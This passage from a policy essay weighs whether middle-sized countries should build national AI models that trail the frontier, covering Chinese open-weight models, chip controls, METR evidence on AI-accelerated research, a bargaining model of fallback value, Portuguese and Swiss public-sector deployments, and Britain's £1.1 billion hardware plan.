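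### Customers and what they teach

Korean steelmakers had to satisfy foreign buyers, and AI developers can face the same discipline much sooner, because anyone in the world can try a new open-weight model on the day it comes out and drop it the next. Chinese models have passed this test. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) judges that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming jobs that took Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion. It adds that hardly anyone had used DeepSeek-R1 for economically valuable work, despite its fame.

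Moonshot gets paid for some of this foreign use. A company that earns over $20 million a year from hosting models must negotiate a separate agreement before it can offer Kimi K3.

A developer learns less from use of its model abroad than from use at home. Fireworks, an American company that hosts open models, processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. When a customer runs Kimi on Fireworks, Moonshot doesn't normally see the conversation, so it can't learn from the model's mistakes. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own services, and *Against Comparative Advantage* points out that a lab can use the results of real work to reward a model during reinforcement learning. Learning from use therefore favours the leaders in AI, as it did in aircraft and chips, and a follower that gives away its weights is at a greater disadvantage.

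### Chips and the growing cost of entry

China clearly has worse access to equipment than POSCO and TSMC had, because they could buy their machines abroad. The Dutch government has never let ASML, TSMC's supplier, sell its most advanced machines to China, so the Chinese company SMIC makes Huawei's AI chips with older ones. The US government has limited sales of Nvidia's chips to China since 2022.

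The shortage limits what Chinese developers can do with a good model. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because it didn't have enough computing power to serve more users. Releasing the weights let other companies run the model on their own chips. DeepSeek has done some of the difficult engineering needed to use Huawei's chips, which will help other Chinese developers even if the chips stay behind Nvidia's.

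Economies of scale and the speed of the leader both make catching up harder in AI than it was in steel. A newcomer to steel could build one efficient mill and run it for decades, while the cost of entry at the AI frontier at least doubles every year. Nippon Steel's product in 1985 was much like its product in 1973, but the best closed AI model gained about 30 points on Raschka's index between September and December 2026.

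### What does it cost to come second?

Users lose little by choosing a second-best model for ordinary work, and they get a much better deal than Brazil's computer buyers did in the 1980s. Mozilla finds that either an open or a closed model will do for tasks that take a person less than eight hours. In early September, the best open model trailed the best closed model by three points on Artificial Analysis's index, at 60 percent of the price.

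Developers are in a much worse position. A second-rate steelmaker can survive by charging less, but a national developer whose model is worse than Kimi K3.1 Pro has to compete with weights that anyone can download for free. China's success has therefore made it harder for other countries to sell their own models, even though it has given them easier access to good ones.

### Which advantages does a middle-sized country have?

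| Advantage | China | A middle-sized US ally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Published methods and open weights | Yes | Yes, the same ones |
| Distillation | Possible, and getting harder with American models | The same, and it can learn from Chinese open weights too |
| Advanced chips | Limited imports and weaker domestic chips | Can usually buy Nvidia's, but can't make its own |
| Engineers | Many, spread over several strong companies | Often good, but few |
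| Private capital | Tens of billions of dollars | South Korea has it; most others rely on the state |
| Home market | Huge, and closed to OpenAI and Anthropic | Small, and open to both |

The first two advantages cost almost nothing, and they explain much of how Motif could build a respectable model for $15 million. They don't give a country an edge over other followers, who all have the same papers and weights. Access to chips is an advantage over China, but only for as long as the US government allows it. Kan and colleagues observe that Korea can pay for land, power and buildings, but can't buy a competitive chip industry or guaranteed supplies.

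A large market is the hardest condition to meet. If Canada shut out the American labs, its developers would gain only about 40 million potential users, and Canadian companies would lose the best tools. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that countries pool their efforts in regional projects. The European Union has enough people and money for such a project, but its governments would have to keep to an agreed division of work for longer than they did with Unidata.

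### What happens when AI speeds up the research?

All of this assumes that leaders and followers do research in roughly the same way. That may be changing, because the frontier labs now use their own best models to build the next ones.

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a record of its pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If the model gives probability p to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln(p), and the published figure averages this over many tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledges that the record shows competitors where OpenAI stands, but considers shared safety measures more urgent.

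*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR, covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on text from OpenAI's own code. It finds that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of tokens the model is choosing between. It was falling by 2 percent a year and is now falling by 14 percent a year.

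If AI researchers caused this, followers with weaker models have reason to worry. But *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI may have fixed its problems with pre-training and then used chips it already had. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pre-training for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March as two years of research bearing fruit at once. The record fits this account, since GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, though the test set is small (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

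Loss is in any case an incomplete measure of who is ahead. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which also publishes Anthropic's loss curve, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning produced much of the frontier's progress between 2023 and 2025, as well as DeepSeek-R1.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports more direct evidence from Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a wide range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. The estimate fell to 1.4 times when METR included other labs' models.

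The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), doubts that AI is the main cause of Anthropic's faster progress. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason, and Anthropic's doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from reinforcement learning a year later. That would be good news for followers, because a secret method would have spread to a rival in about a year.

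Suppose METR is right, and that a follower starts four months behind a leader that has just doubled its pace. After a year, the outcome depends on how much of the speed-up the follower shares:

| Follower's pace | Lag after a year | Gap in ability, in months of progress at the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 8 months | 16 |
| 1.5 times as fast | 5 months | 10 |
| Twice as fast | 2 months | 4 |

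In the last row, the gap in ability is the same as at the start, but the lag has halved because the leader now covers that distance in half the time. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days may therefore be less of an improvement on Kimi K3's 95 days than it looks.

Followers seem to be keeping up with the labs' public models. Mozilla estimates that the length of task an open model can finish doubles every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. But the labs also have stronger models that they haven't released. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) finds that Anthropic's acceleration is clear only when those models are included. Followers could therefore be keeping pace with released models while falling further behind unreleased ones.

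The labs are also guarding what they learn. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic evidently thinks leaks would help its rivals a good deal. As AI makes research more productive, each leaked or published method is worth more to a follower, so the leaders have more reason to prevent leaks.

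Limited computing power could reduce the leaders' advantage, because AI can propose thousands of experiments but running them takes chips. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, observes that research has become about twice as fast without hitting that limit, but that the limit could still slow it later. If it does, having the most chips would become more important relative to having the best AI researchers. Followers would gain some time, but a national project with a thousand chips would still be badly placed to catch up.

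A follower can also use AI for its own research. The cheapest way is to rent a frontier lab's model, and a Korean team that did so would get some of the speed-up. But the team would then depend on that lab for the work meant to make it independent, and an order like the one in June 2026 would slow its research the same day. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about three months behind the best public model, would be a safer assistant if the team had enough spare chips to run it.

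## Is a national model worth having if it trails the frontier?

A model that trails the frontier will rarely be anyone's first choice, but a country could still want one as a fallback to keep services running if it loses its preferred foreign model. A fallback can also help while the country still has access, because a government that can walk away from a deal doesn't have to accept whatever terms the supplier asks for.

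### What a fallback does to the price

A simple bargaining model shows how much the second benefit might be worth. Suppose access to a frontier model is worth V a year to a country, and its best fallback is worth F. If it buys access at price p, it is better off by V − p − F than it would be with the fallback. The lab gains p, assuming that serving the country costs nothing. If the two sides split the gain equally, these amounts are the same:

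p = V − p − F, so p = (V − F)/2

Let V be 100. A country with no fallback pays 50. If it can download free foreign weights worth 60, it pays 20. If it also has a national model worth 65, it pays 17.5, so the national model saves it only 2.5 a year.

The saving is much larger if foreign developers stop releasing good weights. The country would keep the copies it had already stored, but they would fall behind newer models. Say that an ageing copy is worth 40:

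| Best fallback without a national model | Its value | Price without a national model | Price with one worth 65 | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New open weights | 60 | 20 | 17.5 | 2.5 |
| An ageing copy | 40 | 30 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Nothing | 0 | 50 | 17.5 | 32.5 |

A cut-off makes the fallback more valuable. In normal times, each extra point of F saves the country half a point on the price. During a cut-off the country is actually using the fallback, so each extra point is worth a full point. If q is the share of the time that the country expects to be cut off, the national model is worth

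(gain in F) × (1 + q)/2

With q at 5 percent, that comes to 2.6, 13.1 and 34.1 points for the three rows of the table.

To compare this with a programme's cost, suppose V is $2 billion a year, so that each point is worth $20 million. While good open weights stay free, the national model is worth about $53 million a year. That would cover a training bill like Motif's $15 million and a decent number of salaries, but not a programme costing $100 million a year. If new open-weight releases stopped, the same model would be worth about $263 million a year.

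### Why the real gain may be smaller

The example assumes the national model is better than the free one. Only the best fallback counts, so a national model worth 50 adds nothing when the country can download one worth 60. No national model is as good overall as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. A national model can only be better for particular tasks, such as those in a neglected language or those where officials need to inspect the training data. A country might also gain those five points by fine-tuning foreign weights, which cost SEA-LION's developers thousands of dollars in computing rather than millions.

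Competition between labs also keeps prices down. If OpenAI charges too much, a ministry can turn to Anthropic. If the rival's model is worth 95, the price falls to 2.5 and the national model has no effect on it. Most customers pay the published price rather than bargain.

But a rival American lab offers no protection if Washington orders a cut-off. If competition already keeps prices down, the national model's remaining value is what it adds during a cut-off. At a 5 percent chance of a cut-off, that value is a quarter of a point, or $5 million a year, while new open weights are available, and $25 million a year if the alternative is an ageing copy.

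A government may also have to bargain with Washington over political conditions for access to frontier models. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites a report that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told the Japanese government during a visit that selected Japanese banks would get access to Anthropic's Mythos. A country with a decent model of its own could more easily refuse any political condition attached to such an offer. This benefit is hard to quantify, but for some governments it may be the main reason to have a national model.

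### Work that a trailing model already does

A local model is the first choice for some work because the documents can't leave the organisation. The Swiss canton of Ticino has to translate many confidential documents between languages such as German, French, Romanian and Ukrainian. Its computing centre has installed a translation tool based on Apertus, according to EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino*. Swissinfo reports that the migration office benefits most because it handles personal documents in many languages.

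Apertus was roughly two years behind the best American models when it came out, but that matters little if it translates a residence permit accurately. But Ticino could have kept its documents just as private by running downloaded weights from Google or Alibaba. Apertus has two advantages over those models: anyone can examine its training data, and its developer is under Swiss law. Both matter to a public body, but less than being able to run a model in-house at all.

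Evidence from Portugal supports the same conclusion. The government's website, gov.pt, has had a chatbot from a large technology company since January 2025. It answers questions on more than 2,300 public services, including passports and pensions. *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (Branco, Gomes et al., 2026) describes an alternative chatbot, built with the agency responsible for the website, that runs entirely on local machines.

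Their best system uses Gervásio 70B, which the team made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 further on Portuguese text. A search program finds pages from gov.pt relevant to the user's question, and the model answers from up to three of them. The team stored each weight in 4 bits, so the 70 billion weights take up about 35 gigabytes and fit on a single graphics card with 48 gigabytes of memory.

The researchers wrote 146 questions and then a wordier version of each. The website answered most of them but not 21, including one about how to claim a refund for a tarot reading. Another model scored each response from 0 to 5 by how closely its meaning matched a reference answer. The team also tried 61 questions that a government chatbot should decline, such as a request to diagnose depression.

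| System | Direct questions | Wordy questions | Improper questions declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gervásio 70B with search | 4.14 | 3.97 | 98% |
| gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 | 100% |
| Gervásio 70B alone | 3.53 | 3.55 | 87% |
| Llama 3.3 70B alone | 3.29 | 3.45 | 92% |
| Qwen 32B alone | 3.31 | 3.10 | 90% |
| Gervásio 8B with search | 2.84 | 2.70 | 97% |

The local system did about as well as the commercial one. Its main fault was that it rejected 6 percent of legitimate questions as outside its subject.

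The scores deserve some caution too. The judge was Llama 3.3 70B, the model on which Gervásio is built, so it may have favoured answers phrased like its own. The team had also created Gervásio, and nobody checked the scores against the opinions of people who needed a passport. But a large gap in quality would probably have shown up anyway.

Search contributed more than the Portuguese training did. Gervásio scored 0.61 points higher on direct questions with search than without it, but only 0.24 points higher than the plain Llama. The study didn't test Llama with search, which would have shown whether Portugal needed its own version. It is good evidence that a government can run a useful chatbot without a frontier lab, but much weaker evidence that doing so requires a national model.

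Speed was less impressive. On ten Nvidia L40 cards, with 100 people asking questions at once, 95 percent of 100-token answers (a short paragraph) arrived within 30 seconds. With 500 people, the time rose to 89 seconds. The team ran the models with llama.cpp, which is popular for running models on modest hardware. Software designed for heavy traffic would probably be faster. Branco and colleagues give no budget, but ten such cards should cost less than $100,000, so the agency could afford to buy more.

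### Work that needs the frontier

Translating a permit or answering a pension question only requires a model to meet a fixed standard. A model that trails the frontier is enough for such work once it meets that standard. It will still be enough in five years, because Ticino's translations don't get worse when OpenAI releases a better translator.

In other work, the result depends on how good the opponent's model is. *Against Comparative Advantage* puts national security in this group, along with markets where a small lead grows quickly and the winner takes most of the sales. Cybersecurity is the clearest case, and even the best open-weight models are about half a year behind the frontier there.

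*Against Comparative Advantage* says that a national model should provide an "always-on fallback" where small differences in capability matter, while accepting that it won't match the frontier. Being behind does the most damage in those areas, which is a problem for the fallback argument. Its defenders would have to reply, reasonably, that a defence ministry cut off from American models is still better off six months behind than a year behind. But in that case the fallback only limits the damage from losing access and doesn't substitute for it.

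Defence ministries have more to gain from a national model than other users do. They may refuse to rely on Chinese open-weight models for fear of hidden behaviour, and the American ones are weaker because American labs have little reason to give away models that compete with their own products. For a ministry that rules out Chinese models, the free alternative might be worth 45 rather than 60, so a national model worth 55 would be an improvement. That model would have to be much better than what most governments have produced so far.

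### Should a government pay for its own lab?

*Against Comparative Advantage* makes the most developed case for building a national model even if it trails the frontier. It proposes a state-backed lab that brings together a country's scattered researchers and chips, with support from large domestic companies that don't want to depend on American AI. SoftBank, Sony and Honda already back Japan's project. The lab would try to improve on the best open-weight models, while the government's priority would remain keeping access to American models. Companies and the security services could add private data and build specialised systems on the lab's weights.

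Much of this depends on whether the lab gets ahead of the best open-weight models. If it did, other countries would use its weights, and American companies might release better ones in response. Otherwise, domestic companies would have little reason to build on its model instead of Moonshot's. Motif has shown that a small team can do good work, but it has not yet produced the best open-weight model.

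Tanner and colleagues see more risk in such projects. They warn that domestic systems may perform worse than foreign ones and leave governments with stranded or underused investment. They also worry that separate national systems could slow the spread of AI and make the countries that build them less competitive. They instead propose managed interdependence, which includes requiring portability in technical standards and public contracts so that a ministry can move its work between suppliers.

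Being able to switch models easily can be worth more than having a better fallback. The bargaining example assumed that switching to the fallback would take no staff time and cause no disruption. If these took 15 points off the fallback's value, free weights worth 60 would count as only 45, and the price of frontier access would rise from 20 to 27.5. Removing that loss would save 7.5 points, three times what the national model saved. A government could do this by keeping its prompts and test questions in a form that works with any model, and by occasionally running a service on the fallback for a day.

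The warning about slower adoption applies mainly to governments that force people to use the national model. With free open weights as its fallback, the country in the example pays 20 for frontier access worth 100, a net gain of 80. If the government made everyone use the national model, worth 65, the country would avoid the bill of 20 but be 15 points a year worse off. Brazil's computer buyers were in much the same position in the 1980s.

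The Tony Blair Institute puts even more weight on speed. In the foreword to the paper by Song and colleagues, Blair writes that countries which deploy AI quickly "will gain a lasting advantage". Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, has been a major donor to the institute, and Oracle sells the kind of service that fast deployment requires. Blair's point still holds for a government that would otherwise wait several years for a domestic model. But a ministry can use the best foreign model today and keep open weights on its own servers as a fallback.

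A government also can't hire a research team on the day open releases stop. Training a modest model every year or two keeps engineers in practice, and they can spend the rest of their time adapting and testing foreign weights. On the figures above, this is easier to justify than trying to build a leading model, because most of the cost is salaries and the skills are useful even if the country never needs its own weights.

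### Sharing the bill

A model costs about as much to train for Estonia as for Germany, but Estonia benefits far less from it. If V is $200 million instead of $2 billion, the $53 million benefit falls to about $5 million, which wouldn't pay for Motif's computing. Ten countries of that size could justify the cost by sharing one model.

OpenEuroLLM, Europe's main attempt at a sovereign model, brings together about 20 universities, companies and computing centres to build open models for all the EU's official languages. Its €37.4 million budget and use of Europe's shared supercomputers are enough for a respectable model, but the partners have to split the money and cover 24 languages with it. Commercial developers would give some of those languages little attention, so even a model that trails the frontier could be the best available for a few of them.

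Pooling computers failed at Unidata partly because the partners made different machines and one of them could leave. Open weights are easier to share because each government can keep a complete copy, so a partner that left couldn't take the model with it. The next version would still depend on enough partners agreeing to pay, and on someone having the authority to decide what goes into it.

Companies can also combine, as they did when the Canadian developer Cohere acquired Germany's Aleph Alpha in 2026. The combined company can make decisions faster than a consortium and sell to governments in both countries. But a German ministry that chose Aleph Alpha because it was German now has a supplier headquartered in Toronto. Canada is less likely than the United States to cut Germany off, so this may still be a good trade. The ministry would be safer if its contract let it keep the weights and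 use them after any later sale.

*Against Comparative Advantage* recommends starting with national labs linked by informal agreements, because countries setting up a joint lab would first have to agree on who pays and who benefits. The labs could merge later. Starting separately avoids a slow negotiation, but several countries would pay for similar models in the meantime. A cheaper first step would be to share test questions and training data, which each country could use with whatever model it preferred.

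### Britain's £1.1 billion plan

The UK has put most of its new money into hardware. The UK government's *A decisive shift to power British AI* set out a £1.1 billion AI Hardware Plan in June 2026. SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan* describes it as a sovereignty plan, but none of the listed spending is for training a national model. These are its main parts:

| Part of the plan | Money | Progress by early December 2026 |
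| --- | --- | --- |
| National AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million, including £400 million for new kinds of chips | Over £140 million in contracts for the chip firms OLIX, Fractile and Lumai |
| Research and testing of new chips | £120 million | A test laboratory is running real work on British hardware |
| Skills | £45 million | 700 undergraduates have received bursaries |
| Investment fund for hardware firms | Up to £150 million from the British Business Bank | The government was still negotiating terms in June |

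More than £300 million has been "delivered", according to the Cabinet Office's *Over £300 million of investment delivered in six months to reindustrialise Britain* (2026). But the list of achievements includes the £140 million in chip contracts that ministers had announced only two days earlier. In June the government had said it would spend £150 million on such chips over the summer. Signing the contracts is progress, but it will be some time before anyone knows whether the chips can replace Nvidia's.

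The government's hopes for the chip industry also look high. It says a 5 percent share of the world market for AI chips in the early 2030s would bring in $50 billion, or roughly £36 billion. A study it published the same day forecasts that the whole British semiconductor sector will earn about £14 billion in 2030, or £17 billion if growth is strong.

British chip designs would make the country less dependent on foreign chip designers, especially if the chips ran existing models cheaply. But Britain has no factory for the most advanced chips, so the designers would probably have them made in Taiwan. The models would also still be foreign. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting, which advises on such projects, told SC Media UK that businesses hosting open-weight models domestically gain "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty" while the most capable models belong to companies abroad.

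The October budget shows how the government is handling that dependence. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists another £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British AI companies. It also announces a laboratory to detect biological threats, which will get up to £200 million in credits for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Using the best models makes sense in biosecurity, where being behind is dangerous. But if the laboratory builds its work around those credits, it will need a tested alternative before the next export order.

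The government's own advisers want it to go further. In October the Council for Science and Technology urged ministers to draw up an AI sovereignty plan and warned that Britain could otherwise become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*, 2026). MPs had already warned that the UK might not be able to rely on its allies for critical technology.

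Some British companies are not waiting for the state. Cosine, a start-up, is building a model, Lumen Sovereign, from scratch with the support of BT, HSBC and BAE Systems. It is training the model on private data from more than 30 kinds of regulated work, including money-laundering investigations and healthcare administration, and aims to deploy it by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web's *Britain’s Cosine rallies BT, HSBC, and BAE*. The private data could give it an advantage over open-weight models on that work. The fair test would be to fine-tune a leading open-weight model on the same data and compare the two models' performance.

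In November 2026 CETaS, a security research centre at the Alan Turing Institute, published a roadmap for a British open-weight model. The government had rejected a similar idea a few years earlier. *Against Comparative Advantage*, by a former official, reports that the Foundation Model Taskforce decided "BritGPT" was not a good use of taxpayers' money. Since then, training a useful model has become much cheaper and the June directive has made a cut-off easier to imagine, but the free alternatives have also become much better. A British model would be most likely to justify its cost on work that uses data held by public bodies and unavailable to foreign developers, such as health records or court files. The government would then have to decide whether it could safely publish weights trained on that data.
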